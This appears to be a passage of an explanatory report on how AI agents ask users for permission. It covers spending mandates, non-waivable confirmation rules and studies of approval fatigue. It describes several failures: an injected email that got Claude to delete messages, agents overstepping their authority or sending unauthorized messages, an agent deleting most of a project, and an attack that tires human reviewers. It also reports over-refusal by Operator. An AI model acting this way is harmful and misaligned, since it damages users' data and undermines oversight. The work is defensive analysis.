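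A reasonable compromise is to offer narrow permissions in the request itself and keep broad ones on a separate settings page. This keeps users from granting a broad permission just to get rid of a question, without sending them to the settings for every permission, which might frustrate them into turning approvals off altogether, as some Codex users did. Cloudscape leaves out the choice of duration for one-time decisions, such as releasing a new version of a program.

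A request for standing permission should also state what it would let the agent do. "Always allow actions on this site?" leaves the user to work that out. For a webmail account, the question could be "Let the agent send email, delete messages and change forwarding rules without asking?" Many people would probably accept the first version but reject the second.

Permissions should expire by default, because users forget them. Mistral's session-long permission does this automatically. For its permanent switches, Mistral advises users to review their choices periodically, which depends on them remembering to do so. An entry in a list of permissions could make that review quick:

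- Allowed without asking: archive messages
- Where: the webmail account
- Still asks before: sending, deleting and changing settings
- Ends: March 31, 2027
- Used: 212 times, most recently on Friday

Claude in Chrome's settings have a simpler list of the sites the user has chosen to always allow. The user can revoke permission for each site and see a history of permissions. Cloudscape also recommends recording each decision and its scope in the conversation, with a label such as "Approved automatically" where it applies. The record helps users notice that an old permission is still in force.

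Users can't always revoke a permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but an old session still had it when reopened. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two others turned a single decision into a rule that users had no way to prevent or undo.

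Michael and Roesner found that most of the commercial agents they tested let users change permissions over time, while Wang and colleagues found that only two of 21 commercial products supported any narrowing of scope. The two teams surveyed different samples and may not have counted the same things.

### Spending limits in signed mandates

Payments need more precise limits, because an agent told to "buy what I need" could empty a bank account. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of a payment system from Google, expresses such limits as digitally signed documents called mandates. A closed mandate authorizes one particular purchase. An open mandate is a standing permission that lets the agent make a purchase within set limits while the user is away.

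The agent first drafts the open mandate from its understanding of the task. An interface that contains no AI, which AP2 calls the Trusted Surface, then shows the limits to the user and obtains consent. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and presents both documents. Before releasing the payment credentials, the company that supplies them must check the purchase against the limits, using deterministic code rather than a language model. A prompt injection can mislead the agent, but it can't make this code approve a $300 purchase when the limit is $200.

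AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes an example in which the agent may spend up to $200 at one shop, with a permission that expires after an hour. Thirteen seconds after the permission is created, the agent uses it to make a $199 purchase. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

For the weekly restaurant booking, a user might want a mandate that lasts longer:

| Limit | Setting |
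|---|---|
| Payee | Trattoria Rossi |
| Each payment | At most €60 |
| Frequency | Weekly, at most eight times |
| Total budget | €300 |
| Payment method | One particular card |
| Dates | December 7, 2026, to January 31, 2027 |

Five deposits of €60 use up the €300 budget. The check then rejects a sixth, even though the frequency limit would still allow it. To enforce the budget, the system has to keep a record of every earlier payment under the same mandate. If two companies checked payments without sharing their records, each might approve the full €300.

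Like dynamic linking, these limits don't cover what the money buys. AP2 covers that in a separate checkout mandate, which the merchant checks and the payment mandate can refer to. This reference matters in cases like Luitel's shirt, because an old permission to spend $30 at a clothes shop should not authorize a purchase for a different task.

AP2 allows either the user or an approved agent provider to sign an open mandate, and the example uses a provider's key. When a provider signs, the signature does not prove that the user consented, so the shop has to trust that the provider obtained consent. AP2 defines the limit for a single payment in whole cents, but one of the samples sets the maximum at 100.50. If one company reads a limit in dollars and another reads it in cents, they will disagree by a factor of 100.

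According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the card standards body EMVCo is developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorized an agent to do. US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. It describes a category of agents whose authority to act for a user must be limited and revocable, and directs the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways of verifying that authority. Fortune notes that the bill doesn't expressly require records connecting the user's original request to the final payment across all the companies involved.

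## Actions that no standing permission covers

A spending mandate for the weekly restaurant deposit works only if the product lets the agent pay without asking. Several products don't allow this, even if the user would accept the risk. They always require confirmation for payments and for other actions such as deleting files or changing who can use an account.

A non-waivable rule can require the agent to ask every time, leave the step to the user, or refuse.

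### Asking, handing over and refusing

Asking every time suits actions that people often want but whose details change. In one of OpenAI's examples from January 2025, a user told Operator to delete every email under the label "GitHub Notifications". Operator selected the emails, wrote that it was about to delete them and asked whether to proceed. The user may know roughly what is under that label today but not what will be there next month, so a permanent "yes" would cover emails nobody has seen yet.

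A hand-off is better for steps that involve a secret. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how Operator's successor paused at a login page so the user could take control of its browser. The system took no screenshots while the user typed, which helped keep the password from the model, and an attacker can't trick a model into revealing a password it never received. OpenAI has since withdrawn that agent. Its replacement can use a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, and a secure sign-in form sends the password directly to that browser. A fake login page can also fool users, so a second model first checks the request for signs of phishing, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

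A hand-off requires the user to be available and the controls to work. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over, but the reviewer couldn't because the interface had frozen.

Refusal makes sense when a confirmation would not catch the likely mistakes. If an agent proposes to buy 500 shares, the user can easily check the number, but not whether the agent had a good reason to choose that company. Refusal can also protect people other than the user. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from gathering or scraping facial images, and a confirmation would not protect the people pictured because the user who wants the images would approve it.

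### OpenAI's hand-off and always-confirm tiers

OpenAI's current guide for developers requires a hand-off for two things:

- the final step of changing a password
- bypassing a browser's or website's safety barrier, such as an HTTPS warning or a paywall

An HTTPS warning usually means the browser can't verify that its connection to a site is secure. An attacker may be intercepting the traffic, so an agent that clicks through the warning could expose everything it types afterwards.

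The agent must ask immediately before any action in the next tier, even if the user requested it at the start:

- deleting data on the computer or in the cloud
- changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting forms of access, such as API keys (codes that let a program use an account)
- solving a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors
- installing or running newly downloaded software, scripts or browser extensions, or running code in the browser's console
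- sending, posting or submitting something, or otherwise representing the user to a third party
- subscribing to or unsubscribing from notifications
- confirming a financial transaction
- changing system settings, such as the VPN, security settings or the computer's password
- taking actions related to medical care

Below this is the tier in which an explicit first prompt can be enough, for example for uploading a file.

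Most of the actions are on the list because the harm they can do is severe and hard to reverse. Access changes and new software are also dangerous because their effects outlast the task. If an agent gives a stranger an API key, the stranger can keep using the account after the user has stopped the agent, so one mistaken approval can do more damage than many bad emails.

Some items are harder to justify. Unsubscribing from a newsletter is about as harmless as archiving an email, and the user can usually subscribe again. A CAPTCHA exists to protect the website, so the user's permission doesn't settle whether a program should solve it. The two tiers also overlap. Changing a password requires a hand-off at the final step, but changing the computer's password is listed as needing only a confirmation. A developer who isn't sure which rule applies should use the hand-off.

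### Anthropic's three lists

Anthropic has three lists for Claude in Chrome. The first contains "protected actions", which Claude asks about even on a site where the user has chosen "Always allow". For example, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization.

The actions on the second list need explicit permission in every mode. As of November 2026, these were changing permission settings, granting authorizations, entering potentially sensitive information and permanently deleting something.

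The third list contains actions that Anthropic prohibits whatever the user permits:

- buying things or moving money
- trading stocks or making other investments
- giving advice on investments or other financial matters
- opening new accounts
- handling sensitive details from credit cards or identity documents
- downloading anything from a source that isn't trusted
- changing system files
- carrying out instructions found in emails or on web pages

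The last item concerns the source of an instruction rather than a kind of action. Taken literally, it would stop Claude from following a to-do list the user asked it to complete. Anthropic presumably means instructions the user hasn't endorsed, but only a model could apply that distinction.

The table compares these lists with OpenAI's guide. Where OpenAI doesn't name an action, the table uses the closest item on its list.

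| Action | OpenAI's guide for developers | Claude in Chrome, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy something | Ask | Refuse |
| Trade stocks | Ask, as a financial transaction | Refuse |
| Create an account | Ask, as a submission | Refuse |
| Solve a CAPTCHA | Ask | Refuse |
| Permanently delete a file | Ask | Ask |
| Give someone access to an account | Ask | Ask |
| Enter sensitive data | Ask, unless the first prompt allowed that use | Ask, but refuse for sensitive card or ID data |
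| Send a message | Ask | No fixed rule |
| Finish changing a password | Hand over | Ask, if a password counts as sensitive |
| Bypass an HTTPS warning | Hand over | No fixed rule |

Neither company explains why it treats purchases as it does, but differences between the products may partly explain it. OpenAI wrote its guide for developers, some of whom are building shopping agents that need to make purchases. Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, where the user may already be signed in to shops that have a card on file. An attacker could then use a successful prompt injection to spend the user's money without needing the card number.

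Google takes a third approach. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the agent in Chrome would try either to get permission for a purchase or to have the user complete it. In the accompanying illustration, an agent shopping for a T-shirt stops at the payment page and shows a "Take over task" button. In practice, this hand-off may differ little from Anthropic's refusal, because if Claude fills the cart and then declines to pay, the user can finish the purchase in the same browser.

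The two companies differ more on messages. OpenAI wants a confirmation before every message, but none of Anthropic's three lists includes sending one. A user who gives Claude a site grant for a webmail account may have allowed it to send email without asking. Anthropic advises users to supervise work that involves "messages sent as you", but this leaves the checking to the user. Sending should be a protected action, since a misdirected email is at least as hard to take back as a downloaded file.

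### How firm the rules are

A company can train a rule into the model, write it in the model's instructions or enforce it in code. Only enforcement in code works even when the model loses the rule or doesn't follow it. For example, the AI agent OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to ask before acting.

Anthropic mentions training, classifiers, blocked sites and confirmations on its safety page, but doesn't specify which method it uses for each item. When it launched the extension as a test in August 2025, the protections included changes to the system prompt about sensitive data, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*. Code can easily block a site, but a ban on investment advice almost certainly relies on a model, because code can't reliably distinguish advice from a summary of financial news.

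Anthropic's guide also contradicts itself. It says that some actions need explicit permission "regardless of your permission mode", but it says of the "Skip all approvals" mode that "Claude doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically." This leaves it unclear whether Claude would ask before emptying the trash in that mode.

The statements would be compatible if an instruction in the first prompt, such as "empty my trash", counted as explicit permission, or if "doesn't pause" referred only to ordinary actions. The guide doesn't clearly support either reading. A tester could settle the question by asking Claude to free up space in a disposable mailbox without mentioning the trash. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that "Skip all approvals" skips all of them.

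The safety page is also inconsistent about entering sensitive information, which Anthropic lists first as something Claude confirms with the user and further down as something Claude is not allowed to do at all.

OpenAI's tiers raise a different problem because the developer runs the harness and decides whether to build the gates. OpenAI tells developers to enforce the rules in their applications but can't add a gate to someone else's software. It does directly control the model, which follows OpenAI's confirmation policy as well as the developer's. The GPT-5.5 card connects this arrangement to OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, in which some instructions take priority over others. If OpenAI's policy requires confirmation for a payment, it should therefore override a developer's instruction never to ask for one, but the card doesn't specify how far developers can loosen the rules.

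A rule that the agent must always ask before sending doesn't guarantee that it will, even when the policy is unchanged. In the office tests of September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized communications was 12.9% without the confirmation policy and 8.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 1.7% and 1.4%. These tests were adversarial, so rates in ordinary use should be lower.

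OpenAI also tested what happens when a user tries to waive all confirmation requests. In September 2026 it described dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and follow up on tasks by email, text message and Slack. Testers told some dots never to ask for permission and to work entirely on their own. The first round of testing exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. OpenAI then revised the confirmation policy and reported that this mitigated the problems in the scenarios it tested, but it gave no success rate.

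The dots harness gives the confirmation policy a higher priority than Codex does. This makes the policy harder to override, though it still depends on the model following instructions. In another test, dots worked through a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority changed, often without the user mentioning it. Moderate violations of those limits occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. No run contained a severe violation, and the moderate ones included making an unrequested edit to a shared document. Still, agents that run for weeks will face much longer series.

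### Exceptions in OpenAI's own products

OpenAI's guide says that agents should always confirm before sending a message, but some of its own products let users waive this confirmation. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and send messages on Mac. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) reported that sending required approval by default. Users can turn off approval for a particular conversation by choosing "Always allow sending to this chat", according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026).

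This standing permission is fairly narrow because it fixes the destination to one chat, so the agent can't use it to write to a stranger. But the agent can still send anything to that chat, including a private document or an invitation for the wrong day.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a setting called "Allow all actions", which lets ChatGPT perform a connected app's supported actions without asking again. The setting may be available for an individual app, but it isn't in the standard selector that sets the default for every app. When ChatGPT asks about an action that needs an additional safety review, it doesn't offer "Always allow". Leaving out the button is a simple and effective way to keep users from waiving a rule, because they can't accidentally grant a permission the interface doesn't offer.

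According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that companies build for their staff require human approval by default for actions that change something. The agent's author can change this setting, so an employee who uses the agent may lose a confirmation that someone else waived.

The cloud browser is stricter. Even if a user allows it to visit every website, which OpenAI advises against, it will still ask before making a payment or booking. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* similarly says the agent will ask before making purchases or sharing personal information. These products keep permission to visit a site separate from permission to take consequential actions there, which prevents the main danger of a per-site grant.

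Google also gives developers some control over confirmation. Its model for operating a computer comes with a safety system that can mark a proposed action as allowed, in need of confirmation or blocked, according to Google's *Computer use* documentation. Developers can disable some of the safety policies, though this doesn't guarantee an end to confirmation requests and applications must still handle them, according to a June note recorded in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to that documentation. But the developer's own code performs the click, so Google depends on that code to wait for the user's answer.

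### How the lists have changed since 2025

The companies have moved several actions from one kind of rule to another:

| Action | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by OpenAI's browser agents | Operator, January 2025: ask before purchases, refuse banking transactions | Cloud browser, July 2026: stop. Later in 2026: ask |
| Signing in through the cloud browser | July 2026: stop | Later in 2026: hand over |
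| Purchases by Claude | August 2025: ask | August 2026: refuse |
| Permanent deletion by Claude | August 2026: refuse | November 2026: ask |
| Financial sites in Claude | August 2025: blocked | November 2026: ask before visiting |

Operator declined banking transactions, stock trades and other high-stakes decisions, and no user could waive this rule. OpenAI measured a recall of 94% on a synthetic set of such tasks, so Operator failed to refuse about 6% of the tasks it should have. OpenAI had also made Operator especially cautious about harmful requests. On a standard ChatGPT test, it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. That test didn't cover banking tasks, but it shows that a cautious model can refuse many acceptable requests.

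The cloud browser changed fastest. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task stopped if a website required a login or a payment. Within months, users could sign in through a secure form and approve payments in the chat. The earlier limit probably reflected an unfinished product more than a settled view that agents shouldn't make payments.

Anthropic both tightened and loosened its restrictions. BGR reported in August 2025 that Claude would ask before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, and that some of these protections remained in its autonomous mode. A year later, Anthropic's list of prohibited actions included purchases and permanent deletion, which it defined as emptying the trash or deleting emails, files or messages. By November it had moved deletion to the list of actions that need permission.

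Emptying the trash was as hard to reverse in November as in August, and Anthropic's guide doesn't explain why it loosened the rule. Anthropic may have become more confident in its model, or users may have complained that Claude couldn't clean up an inbox. "Non-waivable" means only that the user can't waive the rule. The company can waive it at any time, and someone who learned in August that Claude never permanently deletes anything would have been wrong three months later. Companies should notify users when they loosen such a rule, as banks do when they change the terms of an account.

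### The objection from autonomy

A fixed list of actions that always require confirmation overrides a competent adult's choice. Someone who books the same restaurant every Friday may understand that the agent could pay a €60 deposit for the wrong date, and may prefer that risk to answering 52 questions a year. People already let companies collect bills from their bank accounts automatically. When OpenAI launched Operator, Futurism objected that compulsory confirmations undermined the idea of an agent acting on the user's behalf, because the user can't leave it unattended.

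People who can't easily use a mouse or read a screen may have the most to gain from an agent, but a hand-off returns the step they needed help with. Companies can answer that the user can still order a pizza without the agent, which is fair for most people but doesn't help this group much.

A stronger reply is that some actions harm third parties, and a user can't accept a risk on someone else's behalf. This is a good reason to refuse to scrape facial images, and some reason to require confirmation before sending messages, since an email to the wrong person can expose other people's addresses. But it doesn't justify restrictions on spending the user's own money or deleting the user's own photos.

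Another reply is that the waiver may not come from the user. BGR describes a test in which Anthropic planted an email that called for "mailbox hygiene", told Claude to delete the user's messages and added "no additional confirmation required". Claude deleted them. If no text can waive the confirmation, an attacker gains nothing by adding such a sentence.

This reply justifies banning waivers that arrive through the conversation, but not banning all waivers. A company could accept waivers only on a settings page that the agent can't operate, much as AP2 uses its Trusted Surface for payment limits. Instructions hidden in an email then couldn't create a waiver.

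Coercion is harder to prevent. A scammer on the phone might persuade someone to choose "Always allow" for payments and then use the permission for weeks. Requiring confirmation before each payment would limit the damage if the scammer hung up after the first one. But a scammer who stays on the line, or an abusive partner in the same room, can make the victim approve every payment. A one-day waiting period before a broad waiver of confirmation takes effect, with a notice that lets the user cancel it, might protect more people than repeated confirmation.

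Companies can also point to mistakes that nobody can undo, which are the best argument for limiting what a competent adult can waive. A person who waives all confirmations for deletion doesn't yet know which files the agent will delete, and may not regret the decision until the only copy of a photo album is gone.

However, this argument applies to only some of the actions on the current lists. Users can usually reverse a change to their notifications, and a spending limit caps the loss from a bad purchase even when the shop won't give a refund. A storage service could keep everything an agent deletes for 30 days, which would make a waiver for deletion much less dangerous. The argument also assumes that people read the question, but those who approve it out of habit still lose the photo album.

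Strict rules can also backfire. Some Codex users at OpenAI responded to frequent interruptions by allowing every command that began with "python", far more than they needed. A user who can't waive confirmation for a €60 deposit may similarly switch to an agent that never asks for confirmation.

A better list would be shorter and based on what the user could lose. Users should be able to waive confirmation for the weekly deposit, within a limit they set outside the conversation, and for deletions they can undo. Passwords should stay with the user or a password manager, because the agent rarely needs to know them. The strictest rules should cover actions that weaken later protection, such as creating an API key, forwarding all incoming email to a new address or changing the agent's own permissions. People rarely need to do any of these, so compulsory confirmation would rarely interrupt them.

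## How well people judge the requests

Compulsory confirmation protects a photo album only if the user reads the request and declines it. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people stop a bad request, with results ranging from about 1 in 20 to about 3 in 4. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what else people were doing, how many requests they had already answered and how much information each request included.

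### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lowest figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

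Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command and 910 approved it. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

The testers had none of their own files at stake, though, and some may have noticed the danger but approved the command because a test environment seemed a safe place to run it. Developers have more reason to be careful with their own projects. On the other hand, people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, which would make 13.6% too high. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

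The drop from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the command appeared at a random point. If the timing wasn't random, fast clickers may have been more likely to reach 50 requests before they saw the command, and part of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome a low figure for human reviewers. It used the result to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The human figure may still be right, but a replication by someone without a product to support would be very useful.

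### What an approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most requests are probably safe.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfectly careful user declines those 5 and approves 99.5%, while someone who never reads the requests approves all 1,000. A user who approves 97% declines 30, at least 25 of them for reasons other than danger, such as wanting the work done differently.

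Browser warnings raised the same problem in 2013. Google Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the browser's warnings about insecure connections. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013), the researchers thought people might be ignoring valid warnings, or the browser might be annoying them with invalid ones.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Anthropic reads this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They may, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but they would rarely reject a command that lists files for that reason.

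Planting bad requests, as the vendor did, is a better test of attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this for companies that rely on human approval. The harness shows reviewers proposals that contain a material error and blocks these proposals before they take effect. The company also records how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal and how long approvals take, since someone who approves a 12-line script in half a second hasn't read it. If approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than it is set to be.

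### Switching the requests off

Agents take many actions without asking a person for approval. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a request. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules as broad as the "python" rule that some Codex users at OpenAI had set. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has one that permits almost anything.

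Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file damage and related weaknesses. The user's role in reviewing actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had chosen some form of automatic approval, so there was no request to judge.

One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues examined reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks. In 40% of the reports where they could tell whether recovery was possible, the user could not fully recover the data or secrets involved.

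These users weren't necessarily careless. Zhong and colleagues describe the alternative as answering hundreds of requests in one session.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people read more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how much they approve without close review.

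Developers who reviewed code carefully were also not clearly more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer may study every changed line yet approve, without close review, a command that reads a file of passwords, since reading a file leaves no trace in the code.

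The survey is limited because it relies on self-reports and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions and discarded most of the others because people had answered too fast. Five of the discarded submissions came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models.

Developers who stop reading requests don't always stop supervising. In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than other users. Relying on interruption instead of approval may be sensible for work that the user can reverse, but it's a poor choice for an email, which may be sent before anyone interrupts.

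### When judging is the whole task

People caught many more bad requests in experiments where they had nothing else to do:

| Test | What people were doing | Bad requests shown | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coding study | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Judging requests | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Supervising a simulated day | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
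| Hossain and colleagues, full facts and consequence | Judging requests | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The share of bad requests may explain part of the gap. If half the requests are bad, a person who checks each one will soon find a bad one. In ordinary use, a person may check dozens in a row, find nothing wrong, and so learn to stop checking. The tests also differ in how hard the bad requests were to recognize, so nobody can say how much each factor matters.

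Some of the "bad" requests in Yan's test were fairly harmless. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task. Only 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling. People were weighing the consequences, so 59.6% may understate how well they protected what they cared about, although none of their own money or data was involved.

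Yan's participants also reported a high sense of control under all three permission systems, even the one where they stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. A company therefore can't rely on users' reported sense of control to judge whether its confirmation requests work.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, describes a larger but less formal test using a browser game. Across 40,000 plays, people missed about a third of the dangerous commands. The author concedes that several commands were ambiguous. One would have let the agent read a settings file for the command line, which is harmless for some developers but exposes the secret keys of those who store them there. Players couldn't know which case applied, and neither can real users who don't remember what is in the file.

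Deception by the agent itself is harder to catch. *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports an experiment with 303 participants in which an attacker had taken over the agent and used it to mislead its user. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, people rarely noticed. Users who are suspicious of an email from a stranger may not think to doubt the assistant that summarizes it.

In the *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) experiment, each participant completed eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, on sites with manipulative designs. According to Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

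### Habituation to warnings and permission screens

People respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. This is called habituation, and it was a familiar problem in computer security long before people supervised AI agents. In the early 2010s, few Android users paid attention to or understood the list of permissions shown when they installed an app. People also tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like ones they had seen before, as Hossain and colleagues recount.

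Browser warnings worked better than their reputation suggests. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, observed more than 25 million warnings in real use in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they continued past a third of Firefox's and 70.2% of Chrome's. All of these rates are below the figure of more than 90% that Wang and colleagues give when they compare approval fatigue to browser users clicking through such warnings.

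The difference between the two browsers suggests that design matters. Google later redesigned Chrome's warning to make the safe choice prominent and put the unsafe one behind an extra click. The share of people who heeded the warning rose from 31% to 58% in a controlled field experiment, according to Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them*, and from 37% to 62% after the release. Google said that too many users still didn't understand the warning, so the redesign had changed their behavior more than their understanding.

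Repetition should also make people pay less attention to agents' requests, and the effect is probably stronger than with browser warnings. Browsers show security warnings only when they detect a possible problem, and many people see few of them in a month. A coding agent can make dozens of requests in an hour, nearly all for routine steps, so users learn that "yes" is the right answer. Habituation also spreads between messages that look alike. If a request to delete a database uses the same box and buttons as 60 earlier requests to run a test, users respond to it with the habit they formed on those 60.

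Google's solution transfers less easily to agents. Chrome could steer everyone toward the safe choice because leaving a suspicious site is usually right, but declining an agent's request usually isn't, because most requests are for work the user wants done. If the harness always made "Deny" the easy choice, people would learn to take the extra step to approve every time.

### What share of bad actions a gate stops

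These results allow a rough estimate of what a gate achieves. If the agent asks in 94% of the cases where it should, as GPT-5.5 probably did in OpenAI's general confirmation test, and the person blocks 13.6% of the bad requests, the gate stops

0.94 × 0.136 = 0.128

or about 12.8% of the bad actions. With the 5% rate from late in a session, it stops about 4.7%.

These inputs come from different systems. OpenAI's test covers an agent that operates a computer, while Anthropic's testers answered requests in a coding study. The multiplication also assumes that the person is equally likely to catch any bad action the agent asks about. In practice, a confusing page may cause the agent to skip the question in one case and mislead the user in another. The estimate is therefore only an illustration, but replacing the human rate shows how much depends on it:

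| Bad requests that the person blocks | Bad actions that the gate stops |
|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 or more requests) | 4.7% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic, all testers) | 12.8% |
| 17% (Anthropic, early in a session) | 16.0% |
| 59.6% (Yan, every action) | 56.0% |
| 75.8% (Hossain and colleagues, fullest preview) | 71.3% |

Even an agent that always asked would raise the 12.8% only to 13.6%, so improving when agents ask can achieve little unless people also get better at answering.

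OpenAI's 2025 estimate that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90% looks doubtful given these figures. However, an ordinary user may be much better at noticing that a message is addressed to the wrong Anna than a tester is at recognizing a dangerous command.

### Attention as a limited budget

Turan models a reviewer's attention as a budget that each request uses up. The reviewer judges a certain number of requests perfectly, which Turan calls the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%:

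reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests so far − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th request, 70% of them at the 40th and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this curve to the 125 difficult coding actions from the test of disagreement about risk. A guard gave each action a risk score, and any action above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold meant that fewer dangerous actions ran without a request, but it also tired the reviewer sooner. The safest setting was always somewhere below asking about everything:

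| Capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that got through | If the agent asked about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Under the model, an attacker could also get past the gate by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones, so that the reviewer is tired by the time it appears. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends about 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack doesn't begin to work until there are about 100 harmless actions.

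Turan states that these results come from a simulation, not from people, and follow from the assumed curve. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes another simulation, in which each request in a session of ten tasks makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of the policies for when to ask changed with the assumed strength of this fatigue effect. The paper concludes, more cautiously than Turan, that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

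Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of the idea. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, and the user blocks 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 and 5% in the rest. Overall, the user blocks 11% of the dangerous requests. If a filter lets the 50 safest actions run without asking, the user sees only the other 50 requests and blocks 17% of the dangerous ones. Even if the filter lets some dangerous actions run, the user still blocks more than 11% of the total as long as the filter misses fewer than about a third of them.

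The budget model seems right that asking people for fewer approvals can protect them more. But it assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which Turan acknowledges is too optimistic. In Anthropic's test, even testers early in a session approved 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue within a session can't explain those approvals, so rest alone won't prevent them. The testers may have brought a habit of approving requests from earlier work, or they may not have understood the commands.

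### Remedies for approval fatigue

Few of the proposed remedies have evidence from people who were approving an agent's actions:

| Remedy | Best available evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Yan's experiment with agents | No clear gain in a short session |
| More informative requests | Hossain and colleagues' experiment with agents | Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 24.2% |
| Plan review | Claude Code usage data | Users rejected 39% of plans |
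| Delay | Studies of other AI advice | Better decisions, if the delay is well framed |
| Typed confirmation | Chrome's extra click | More people heeded the warning, but other parts of the design changed too |
| Varied layout | Experiments with security dialogs | No test with agents |

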